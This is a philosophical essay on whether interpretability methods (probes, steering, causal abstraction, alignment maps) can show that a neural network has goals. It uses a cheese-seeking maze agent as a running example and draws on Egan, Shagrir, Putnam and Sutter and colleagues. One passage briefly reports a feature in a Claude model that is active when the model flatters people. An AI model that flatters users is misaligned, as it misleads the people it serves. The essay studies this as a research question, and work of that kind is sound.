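"Cheese", "the rewarded object" and "the yellow object" all fitted the training mazes, so they are rival descriptions of what g represents, roughly as "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are for the frog's state. Suppose that the researchers add a yellow ball, that g rises when the ball is near, and that the agent runs to the ball. Both facts about g and the agent go into the theory. On the gloss "wants cheese", the agent has mistaken the ball for cheese, while on the gloss "wants yellow things", it has got what it wanted. Egan's view implies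 that there need be no further fact about which gloss is right. More evidence might help. If the agent immediately leaves the ball for the cheese, it is much more natural to speak of a mistake, but what the agent does at the ball also belongs in the theory.

Unlike the frog's state, a goal involves an attitude toward its content. In her book, Egan extends her view to beliefs, treating "she believes that it is raining" as a way to pick out a complex of causes. Orlandi replies that we still need a way to tell such a belief apart from a hope with the same content. Much of that difference presumably lies in what the state does, and so would fall within the theory proper, though what a state must do to count as a desire is a separate question.

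### Finding the state in the first place

Nobody can write down a theory about g until they have found g. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan's division fails at this step. A brain does not come already divided into vehicles, so experimenters look for a signal that goes along with some variable in the experiment, such as the onset of a cue. They provisionally take the signal to represent that variable, then repeatedly revise both their choice of signal and what they take it to represent. They may end up with a different signal, such as the timing of a cell's firing instead of its rate, or the activity of a whole population instead of one cell. Since the assumed content guides the whole process, Mace and Roskies call putting that content outside the theory a "verbal maneuver".

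William Bechtel had earlier made a similar argument based on place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. He held that much of neuroscience aims to find out what such cells represent. Egan answered that the real achievement was to specify what makes the cells fire and how their firing guides the rat. She thinks that once researchers know this, the claim that a cell represents a place adds nothing of theoretical importance.

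Egan draws the same distinction in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*. She says the variable in the experiment is one of the objective facts that help to determine content, not content itself, and its relation to the signal is an essential part of the theory. She agrees that a provisional content may lead researchers to a vehicle, but says this does not make the content part of the resulting theory. She adds that scientists want their theories to hold even where the gloss that helped to build them would not apply.

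The maze agent fits her reply well, because the probe's labels recorded only destinations. Mace and Roskies are right that nobody would have picked out w from the other directions without labels of this kind, but writing the labels required no opinion about what the agent wants.

Language models are a harder case for Egan's view. To find a direction for "evil", as Anthropic did, somebody has to judge which responses are evil. There is no destination to record instead, so the experimental variable is itself described in terms of goals and character. A reader of Egan's summary raised the general worry that the thing to be explained is already described in terms of content. Egan agreed, but replied that the explanation need not use those terms. That is a good reply for Marr's filter, because somebody did explain it without them. Researchers who can describe a direction only as the one that goes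 with responses people call evil have not yet produced such an explanation.

### Which computation is it?

Oron Shagrir accepts Egan's claim that computational theories refer to vehicles and mathematical content. He doubts that she can keep cognitive content out of the choice between one computation and another. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, uses an electronic gate that behaves as follows:

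| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

If a high voltage means "true", a certain logic gate computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is. If a low voltage means "true", the same gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are. An engineer could connect this gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm in two ways. In the first, a touched sensor sends a high voltage, and the arm moves when either sensor is touched. In the second, a touched sensor sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only when both are touched. OR explains the first arm's behavior and AND explains the second's. Since the gate is the same, something outside it must determine which function explains the behavior, and Shagrir proposes that this is what the voltages represent. If he is right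 and content is a gloss, then the computation itself is partly a gloss, and Egan can no longer be a realist about it.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan agrees that outside facts determine which computation the gate performs, but denies that they are facts about representation. She argues that they are facts about which voltages the gate receives and what happens as a result. In her view, once an engineer has specified those, the computation is no longer in doubt.

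This deals with the arm but does less for mathematical content. If the wiring explains the movement, "OR" and "AND" start to look like convenient names for what the wiring does, as Shagrir had warned. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin illustrates the difficulty with a device that adds whole numbers from one to nine. One can equally well interpret it as working on American presidents, so that Jackson (the seventh) and Harrison (the ninth) yield Lincoln (the sixteenth). According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses such interpretations in her book because they explain nothing. That is a fair reason to dismiss the presidents, but OR and AND each explain something.

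The maze researchers face a small version of the problem. They could replace w with −w, which would reverse the sign of g, and nothing would change if they also swapped the destinations. How later layers use g determines which sign goes with the cheese. This is a causal fact, so Egan's reply to Shagrir works here too. It is harder to say whether the reply works when researchers may choose any mapping, however contrived, and there are proofs about that question.

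### Errors that different networks share

Facchin's second argument is about artificial networks. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and computes a probability for each label. To make an adversarial image, someone alters an image so slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, that people see no difference, but the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label. These errors surprised the people who built the classifiers, even though they knew which function the classifiers computed. An image that fools one classifier is likely to fool another in the same way, even one with a different number of layers and different weights.

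Facchin argues that mathematical content cannot explain why different networks make the same error. If it could, those networks should have the same or similar mathematical content, but their content varies. Researchers' explanations rely instead on ordinary content. Zhou and Firestone found in 2019 that people could guess well above chance which label a machine would give to such images. They suggested that the networks, unlike people looking at a plush tiger, do not distinguish between looking like a thing and looking like an actual instance of it. Ilyas and colleagues argued in the same year that the networks rely on features that predict the label in ordinary images but no longer do so after a small alteration. The ordinary content cannot be a stopgap until somebody works out the function the network computes, because that function was known all along.

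The work of Ilyas and colleagues seems to support Egan's view more than it undermines it. It describes which patterns in images correlate with which labels, and which of these correlations survive a small change to the image. Such correlations belong to her ecological component. Facchin doubts this reply, because a classifier has access to the world only through its data, and images that fool one network still fool others after researchers change the training set. But two sets of ordinary photographs may well contain the same fragile correlations, in which case networks trained on either would make the same errors. Facchin adds that Ilyas and colleagues define a small change by human standards of similarity. Egan can accept this, since on her view a system misrepresents only relative to a task that people have in mind, and still computes its usual function when it does. Zhou and Firestone's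 suggestion is harder to restate without appealing to content, although Facchin does not claim that it is the best explanation.

The same question would come up for two maze agents that began training from different random weights and both ran to the empty corner. The numbers in their internal directions would differ, so those numbers alone would not explain the shared error. "Both want the corner" is a short description of what the agents share. The theory itself could describe this at greater length by saying that each agent has a state that responds to the corner's location and steers its moves there.

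### Does leaving goals out count against them?

Someone who accepts Egan's division might conclude that the maze agent has no goals, since the theory does not need them. In *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to this kind of inference in the case of minds, though she largely agrees with Egan about how scientists use the word "represents". She argues that scientific explanations mention only causes because scientists restrict them to causes from the start, not because they discovered that there is nothing else. She borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes and the space of reasons, where people ask whether a belief is justified or an action makes sense. On her view, content is no less real in the space of reasons because scientists leave it out of the space of causes.

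Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, answers that we don't have to choose between explanation and comment. In everyday psychology we attribute causes to behaviour and also judge whether it is rational, and she doubts that we can always separate the two. This brings the two philosophers fairly close. The absence of "wants" from the theory proper is therefore no evidence either way about whether the maze agent wants anything. A network that picks one of four moves may have no place in the space of reasons at all.

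### Is anything testable lost?

Under Egan's division, researchers who treat the goal as a gloss can still predict the result of steering, because the theory proper already covers how the later layers turn the sign of g into moves. She claims more generally that a theory proper can predict what a mechanism will do in any environment, including those where it fails at its usual task. Carnap's distinction between a factual claim and a choice of words led to a similar conclusion.

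Egan's claim is about finished theories, though, and the theory of g is far from finished. The researchers know one number and some of what it does in one kind of maze. Somebody who says that the agent wants cheese will expect more than that, such as that it will find a way round a new wall or ignore a yellow ball. Neither expectation follows from "g rises when the cheese is near and changes the route". If the researchers state these expectations as claims about what g responds to and what it does, the expectations become part of the theory, and a failure counts against it. If they leave the expectations implicit in the word "wants" and call the word a gloss, they can take credit for correct predictions without counting wrong ones against the theory.

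Egan's book makes the risk easy to overlook by likening different contents for the same state to different temperature scales, since 212 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 degrees Celsius pick out the same magnitude. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers denote one property, while the contents she has in mind, ordinary water and a different liquid that resembles it, denote two. The objection also applies to the maze. No experiment could favour Fahrenheit over Celsius, but a test with a yellow ball could count against "wants cheese". The two readings are interchangeable only after the theory includes what happens with the ball, and until then they lead people to expect different results.

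Egan's term "placeholder" describes goal talk at this stage better than "gloss" does. She says that before researchers have worked out the mechanism, a content can serve as a placeholder that guides their search, and that it isn't yet a gloss because there is little or no theory for it to gloss. Many claims about the goals of AI systems are placeholders in this sense. For example, someone notices that the agent seems to be after the cheese and starts to look for whatever is responsible. The placeholder is a guess that the network contains something that responds to cheese and steers the agent towards it, and that guess can be wrong.

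Orlandi asks why such readings work when they do. A realist would answer that the system really has states with that content, while Egan would point to the correlations and causes that the reading was chosen to fit. On either answer, if "the agent wants cheese" still predicts routes in mazes quite unlike the ones used to find w, something in the network explains why the prediction succeeds, and a theory that covered only the old mazes would have left that out.

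## What goes wrong when any mapping is allowed?

The maze researchers read the agent's goal off a single number, using one direction and one cut-off. They could have used a far more complicated rule, even a table of answers for thousands of separate cases. With that much freedom, researchers can find a mapping under which almost any system has almost any goal, so finding one that fits is little evidence that the system has that goal. Philosophers noticed this problem decades before anyone trained a probe, and there is now a proof of it for neural networks.

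### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held in the 1920s that we can learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and nothing about what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. Max Newman replied in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about it. One purely structural claim is that there is a relation which the first of three things bears to the second and the second to the third. A spoon, a shoe and a stamp satisfy this claim, because we can define the relation as the set of pairs {(spoon, shoe), (shoe, stamp)}. Any other three things satisfy it too, so it implies only that there are at least three things. More elaborate structures have the same problem, since any large enough collection has some set of pairs with the right pattern. A Ramsey sentence also begins with "there is", so it has the same weakness wherever it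 implies little about what people can observe.

Suppose the maze researchers claim that some internal property of the agent is present in exactly the runs that end at the cheese. Of their 300 runs, 140 ended there, and the activations differ from run to run. The researchers can write down the 140 lists of activations and define the property as "being one of these". Anyone can compute this property from the activations, and it matches the destinations perfectly. But they could define a property the same way for any other set of runs, such as those that took place on a Tuesday. The claim is therefore true of any agent whose activations differ between runs.

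One way out is to say that only some properties count, such as those that cause something. Then somebody has to specify which ones.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam made a related argument in 1988, that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock lying in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. Call its states over four minutes r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If A stands for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With a different grouping, the rock would implement a different automaton.

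David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the grouping covers only what the rock actually did, while the automaton's rule also covers what the automaton would have done, because it goes from A to B whenever it is in A. If a cloud had passed over in the second minute, the rock would have been in some other state, which the grouping doesn't mention. Chalmers therefore required an implementation to support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a further part of his reply. For automata whose states have several components, he required each component to correspond to a part of the physical system, and the parts to have the same causal relations to each other as the components do.

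This is a good reply to the rock example, and it also rules out the list of 140 runs, because that list implies nothing about what the agent would do if somebody changed its activations. But this reply doesn't limit how contrived the mapping from physical parts to components can be.

### Swapping values between two runs

Causal abstraction, a framework that many interpretability researchers use, is a precise version of a requirement like Chalmers's. Researchers compare a network with a simpler algorithm by changing a value inside both and checking whether the two still agree.

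Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. Given two pairs of items, the answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match, then compares the two results. It has two intermediate variables, one for each pair.

They also build a small network by hand that performs the task. Its inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and its first two neurons compute

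h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

Both h₁ and h₂ are zero when x₁ and x₂ are equal, and exactly one of h₁ and h₂ is positive when x₁ and x₂ differ. The mapping therefore assigns "same" to the first pair when h₁ = h₂ and "different" otherwise.

To test the mapping, we need two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (0, 0, 0, 1). Its first pair is the same and its second pair differs, so the answer is "no". Let the source be (0, 1, 0, 0), for which h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. We run the network on the base, replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source, and let the later layers finish. We then make the matching change in the algorithm by switching its first variable to "different", so it compares "different" with "different" and answers "yes". If the network also answers "yes", the swap counts as a match.

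Interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps that produce a match. If it is 100% across all possible pairs of inputs, the algorithm correctly describes what the network does under all such swaps. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. For example, *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a network with an internal bit that carries the expected information almost perfectly. A probe for that information would succeed even though flipping the bit doesn't change the output.

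Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore add an alignment map, φ, which converts a layer's activations h into a new list z = φ(h) of the same length. They swap some entries of z, then use the inverse, φ⁻¹, to convert the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, first fixes the algorithm and the entries to swap, then trains φ to produce as many matches as possible.

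In the maze, φ could be a rotation that makes the direction w one of the new axes, so that one entry of z equals g up to a constant. Swapping that entry between a cheese run and a corner run would then be a form of steering in which a real run sets the size of the change.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if φ can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, when the swapped values come from real inputs as they did above. The assumptions are:

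1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
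5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

None of these is unreasonable for large networks. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, before training begins, the second holds almost surely for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose there are only two mazes, and the agent makes one move in each, left or right. A layer of two neurons has activations p₁ in maze 1, where the agent goes left, and p₂ in maze 2, where it goes right. Somebody proposes that the agent counts the walls, then goes left if the number is odd and right if it is even. Maze 1 has an odd number of walls and maze 2 an even number, so the proposal gives the correct moves even though the agent ignores the number of walls.

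The proposer defines φ(p₁) = (1, 1) and φ(p₂) = (2, 2), and declares that the first entry stores whether the wall count is odd (1) or even (2). We put the first entry from maze 2 into maze 1, which gives (2, 1). According to the algorithm, the stored value is now "even", so the agent should go right. Neither maze produces (2, 1), so the proposer can choose which activations φ⁻¹ returns for it, and chooses some that make the later layers send the agent right. For (1, 2), the proposer chooses activations that make them send the agent left. The agent's move matches the algorithm's in all four pairings of base and source maze, including those that pair a maze with itself, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

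The general proof extends this trick to all inputs and layers. Because no two inputs share the same activations, φ can give every input its own value in every entry of z. Each entry then identifies the input, so a lookup table can recover any variable from it. After a swap, the swapped entry identifies the source and the unswapped entry identifies the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would output, so φ⁻¹ can return activations that make the network produce the same output. Unused activations are always available because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many activations for each output. The fifth assumption is for runs without a swap, where φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network's output is unchanged.

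This is like the list of 140 runs, except that it also covers interventions. It gets every counterfactual about a swap right, so requiring an implementation to support counterfactuals does not exclude it. We could replace the wall-counting algorithm with "the agent wants cheese" or "the agent wants to avoid cheese but always miscalculates", provided that the replacement gives the right moves in ordinary runs.

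### What trained maps can do

The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, a linear map rotates or reflects them, and a non-linear map is a reversible neural network that can have several layers.

They first tested small three-layer networks on the same task of comparing two pairs. Linear maps fitted the two-variable algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. An earlier study had also found this pattern, which could easily suggest where the network does its comparing. With non-linear maps, the pattern disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

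In the second task, a language model should continue a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia model, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smaller ones never learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and reached 100% on models with random weights.

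An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the largest model almost perfectly from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps fitted well only late in training, and their fit roughly followed the model's performance.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't explain these successes with networks that can't. The maps probably succeed because nearly every test swap combines two different inputs. This lets the map return new activations, and an eight-layer map can learn which ones lead to the right name. In that case, the map rather than the model is solving the task. Low accuracy on test sentences with names absent from the map's training data supports this explanation.

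### One small network, 45,543 readings

Méloux and colleagues found many different explanations even with very simple mappings. Their definition of an explanation includes the mapping, so a new mapping for the same circuit counts as a new explanation.

Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

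A single neuron can often be read in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate with a cut-off of 0.3 and an AND gate with a cut-off of 0.7. The choice of cut-off then affects how one can read the neurons in the next layer. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543. The count excludes readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, so Shagrir's gate, which computes OR or AND depending on which voltage means "true", would not have added to it.

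Méloux and colleagues also took two of the dozens of possible algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such mappings, some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When the search started from circuits, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

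Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. Similarly, if researchers only want to predict or control a network, many explanations may do equally well. That is reasonable for XOR, which has only four inputs, so there is no new input on which the explanations could differ. But people attribute a goal to a system largely to predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tried, where different readings can give different predictions.

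Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident that a network has a single correct explanation. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that explains the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refers only to real entities, traces causes step by step without gaps, and is falsifiable. They contrast this with explanations by purpose, such as that the heart exists to pump blood. "The agent turned left in order to reach the cheese" would be an explanation by purpose, while "The agent turned left because g was positive" could be part of a mechanistic one.

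Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's actual activations. An explanation in terms of goals can meet that standard only if it includes a rule for converting goals into activations, so here too the mapping has to be part of the explanation. The standard would rule out many of the wrong readings if we knew which entities in a network were real. To defend the reality of these entities, they use an argument from philosophy of science that a theory's success in predicting new things would be a miracle if the theory weren't at least roughly true. This argument doesn't support a mapping that works only for the cases used to build it.

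### Keeping the map linear

Researchers have proposed several restrictions on mappings. The most common allows only linear maps, which cannot contain the kind of lookup table used in the proof. Networks may also store information linearly, since their later layers can easily use it in that form. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a list of activations.

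The evidence for allowing only linear maps is encouraging but incomplete. Linear maps followed the language model's progress in the name task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines one towards the linear view, but that they can't formally justify it. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can perform part of the task itself. A linear map will also miss anything the network stores in a non-linear way.

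*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. It starts with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects its output to nothing, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. Yet a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender controlled the verb.

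Some made-up numbers show how. Let the first coordinate be the unconnected neuron, with −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Let the second be the direction that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Both words are singular, so "man" is (−3, −1) and "woman" is (3, −1). The linear map uses a direction halfway between the two coordinates, u = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the value along u from "woman" into "man" works like this:

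- The difference between the source and the base is (3, −1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 0).
- The part of this difference that lies along u is (3, 3).
- Adding it to the base gives (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

The second coordinate has gone from −1 to 2, so the model switches from "is" to "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change along the direction that controls the verb, although the model never connects the two. A careful test would reveal the error in this small example, because swapping between two sentences about women leaves the verb as "is", while the false algorithm requires "are". But the 2026 paper reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps, found such features in practice in a grammatical agreement task and in two-digit addition.

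The maze agent could have the same problem. It might have one direction that registers a yellow object and an unrelated one that steers the agent. A search for "pursuing the yellow object" could link the two, and the agent would then turn as predicted in a steering experiment, even though yellow plays no part in how it normally chooses a route.

### Simplicity and controls

A second proposal is to prefer the simplest mapping or the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would single out one explanation of their XOR networks, and ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Reporting how complex a mapping had to be is still useful. In the name task, only deeper mappings reached perfect accuracy at the start of the model's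 training, but later those with one or two layers did too. Reporting only the best accuracy would have hidden this change in the model.

Researchers had the same debate about probes a few years earlier, because a powerful probe may learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. They then measured selectivity, the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real property and on the control task, to judge how much of its success might be due to memorising. Other researchers have since applied the idea to causal abstraction.

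The maze researchers could give each of a few dozen maze layouts an arbitrary label and train their probe on these labels in the same way. If the probe predicts the arbitrary labels in new runs of those mazes as well as it predicts destinations, its success with destinations is weak evidence about the agent.

A similar check is to compare the result with an untrained network. If a map fits "the agent pursues the cheese" to an agent with random weights as well as to the trained one, the fit is evidence about the map rather than the agent. The non-linear maps in the name task fail this check badly. But a mapping can pass both checks and still be wrong. A parasite feature might pass them, because it uses two directions that exist in the trained network and misrepresents only the connection between them.

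### Fixing the map before the test

Newman's objection, Putnam's rock and the theorem about networks all concern claims that some mapping exists. None of them implies that a mapping chosen in advance will easily fit cases nobody has looked at yet. Constructing the map in the proof requires knowing every input, every possible swap, and the output that the algorithm requires for each. In the example with two mazes, φ is not defined for a third. The proposer could extend it only after seeing the activations in the third maze, and the extension would be a new mapping.

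So the most useful restriction is probably the one on timing, which requires researchers to fix φ, or w and the cut-off, before the test. But the new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters. In the name task, the non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names and badly on sentences with new names. Testing the maze mapping on more mazes of the same size, with the same yellow cheese, would be like testing the non-linear maps only on new sentences with familiar names.

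Writing down the rival mappings beforehand also helps. The method in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* starts with 64 candidate explanations, finds the least demanding intervention on which the remaining ones disagree, drops those that predicted wrongly, and repeats. When the interventions were edits to images, it never needed more than six, because each test can halve the list and 2⁶ = 64. The method works well when the correct explanation is among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for goals.

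Even a mapping that passes such tests may not show where in the network each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that showing this takes more than agreement between the network and an algorithm under interventions. It also requires a condition that assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables.

### Black and white, mine and yours

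Restricting the form of the mapping doesn't help if researchers look for the wrong property, as happened with the Othello network. Kenneth Li and colleagues tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white tile. Linear probes did poorly, so they needed non-linear ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works well for reading whether the tile belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

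The two descriptions contain the same information if you also know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the tile is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A tile is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. This is XOR again, which no linear rule can compute. A linear probe given only m and t would need numbers a, b and c such that am + bt + c is positive for black tiles and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0, so no such numbers exist.

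Someone who allowed only linear maps and the labels "black" and "white" could have concluded that the network had no usable record of the board. The network did have one, but it recorded the board from the point of view of the player about to move. "Black" and "white" described the tiles correctly, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem.

The same could happen with goals. Suppose the maze agent heads for the corner farthest from where it starts. In training it always starts at the bottom left, so this is always the top right corner. If the researchers then vary the starting point, their linear probe for "top right" may fail, and they may conclude that the agent doesn't pursue corners at all. A probe for "farthest corner" might have succeeded. A restriction to linear maps therefore always depends on a vocabulary, which researchers have to choose before they can apply the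 restriction.

### Does a contrived mapping still count?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still keep a permissive definition of implementation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some reversible map, however contrived, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Such a map gives perfect control, since someone who has it can change any variable in the algorithm and get the output the algorithm requires. But Geiger and colleagues deny that every true claim that a network implements an algorithm explains much.

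Geiger and colleagues want a good explanation to predict behaviour in new circumstances, including what the system will do after more training. They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child really uses the general algorithm, she should also manage the task with arrows that point up or down. If she fails, whatever was going on inside her didn't represent sameness in general. A mapping will help with such predictions only if it picks out states that the system uses to handle new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in 2025, who used linear maps to find variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would handle unusual versions of a task. In one version, the models had to judge whether a price lay between two amounts, with the currency changed to Turkish lira.

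They also take some comfort from the difficulty of finding contrived maps, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That seems to be true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the task with two pairs. That algorithm requires the network to keep a copy of the first item, and accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. For the other two algorithms, the non-linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy. Contrived maps can therefore be quite easy to find, so researchers can't rely on difficulty to rule them out.

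The permissive definition is consistent, but it makes "implements" too weak to support a claim about goals. If every agent that moves correctly implements every algorithm for moving correctly, then saying that an agent implements cheese-seeking doesn't distinguish it from one that heads for the top right corner and has only ever found cheese there. Distinguishing them requires a prediction about what the agent will do when the cheese is somewhere else, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

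If any mapping and algorithm are allowed, it is also hard to say that a system has made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows an algorithm almost perfectly but gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs. It is hard to say that the network misrepresents that pair, because there is always a slightly different algorithm that has the wrong answer built in and fits the network exactly. On their definition, the network strictly implements this second algorithm. Suppose the maze agent runs to a yellow ball in maze 212. One algorithm has it seeking cheese in every maze and failing in that one, while another has it seeking the ball in maze 212 and cheese everywhere else, and never failing. To say that the agent took the ball for cheese, we need a reason to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits the runs less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: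 the first algorithm is simpler, and the larger system may treat the unusual response as an error and tend to correct it.

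## What must an internal state do to count as a goal?

A language model will continue a story about a thief better if it tracks the thief's goal. For example, a thief who plans to rob a jeweller's shop is likely to ask about the alarm. Researchers could probably train a probe to read "steal the diamonds" from the model's activations, fix the probe's direction, and then confirm it on new stories. That would support the mapping as an account of what the state represents, but it would not show that the model wants diamonds.

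The model uses this information to write the next sentence, rather than only carrying it. Steering along the direction would presumably make the thief bolder, so the state could pass a steering test as well as a probing test. If the model also controlled a robot in a jeweller's shop, and the same state made the robot reach for the diamonds, the case for calling the state a goal would be much stronger. Whether a state counts as a goal therefore depends on the kind of effect it has, and researchers need a general account of which kinds count.

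*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a real case in which models carry information about an aim without acting on it. The aim is that of a user, who may want something other than what their message literally asks for. Probes could read this intent from the activations several layers before the layer at which it drove the output. By default the models did not act on the intent, but steering could make them do so. Even a model that does act on it is serving the user's aim, though the model may also have its own goal of giving the user what they want.

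### Solving for Karl's desires

Chalmers's project, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to work out a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. Finding the active concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the attitude can be just as hard. Researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models that is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that one can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. The results don't show whether the feature corresponds to the concept, to a mere tendency to flatter, or to an explicit goal of flattering.

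His ideal is a log of a system's attitudes as they change. A sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. To produce such a log, researchers would need a rule for deriving attitudes from computational facts. Philosophers call a general theory of this kind a psychosemantics, after the title of a 1987 book by Jerry Fodor.

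In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Radical interpretation is the task of working out the second from the first. Donald Davidson, who had named the task a year earlier, allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Lewis conceded that his own version was not a real-life task, because nobody knows a person's brain in that much detail. With a neural network, researchers have nearly all the facts that Lewis wanted about Karl, but they still lack a rule for inferring goals from those facts.

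Existing theories supply parts of an answer. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, which is roughly what a probe tests. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives, which is roughly what steering tests. The classic use principle for desire is that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Many philosophers think a complete theory needs both kinds of principle, because a state's use often fits several interpretations of what it represents.

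Information principles work especially badly for goals. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams contrasts believing that there is beer in the fridge with intending to put some there. The belief should match what is in the fridge now, but people usually form the intention when there is no beer there. A state that correlated perfectly with the presence of beer would be a good candidate for the belief but a poor one for the intention. This is another reason probes that work well for beliefs do not carry over easily to goals.

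### Four conditions on belief

Without a complete psychosemantics, philosophers have drawn up lists of conditions for one attitude at a time. Herrmann and Levinstein's list for belief, from 2024, is a good model for the others. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it has four conditions:

- Accuracy: the state tracks the truth.
- Coherence: the system's states of this kind are logically consistent and fit together in meaning.
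- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the system relies on the state to produce its output.

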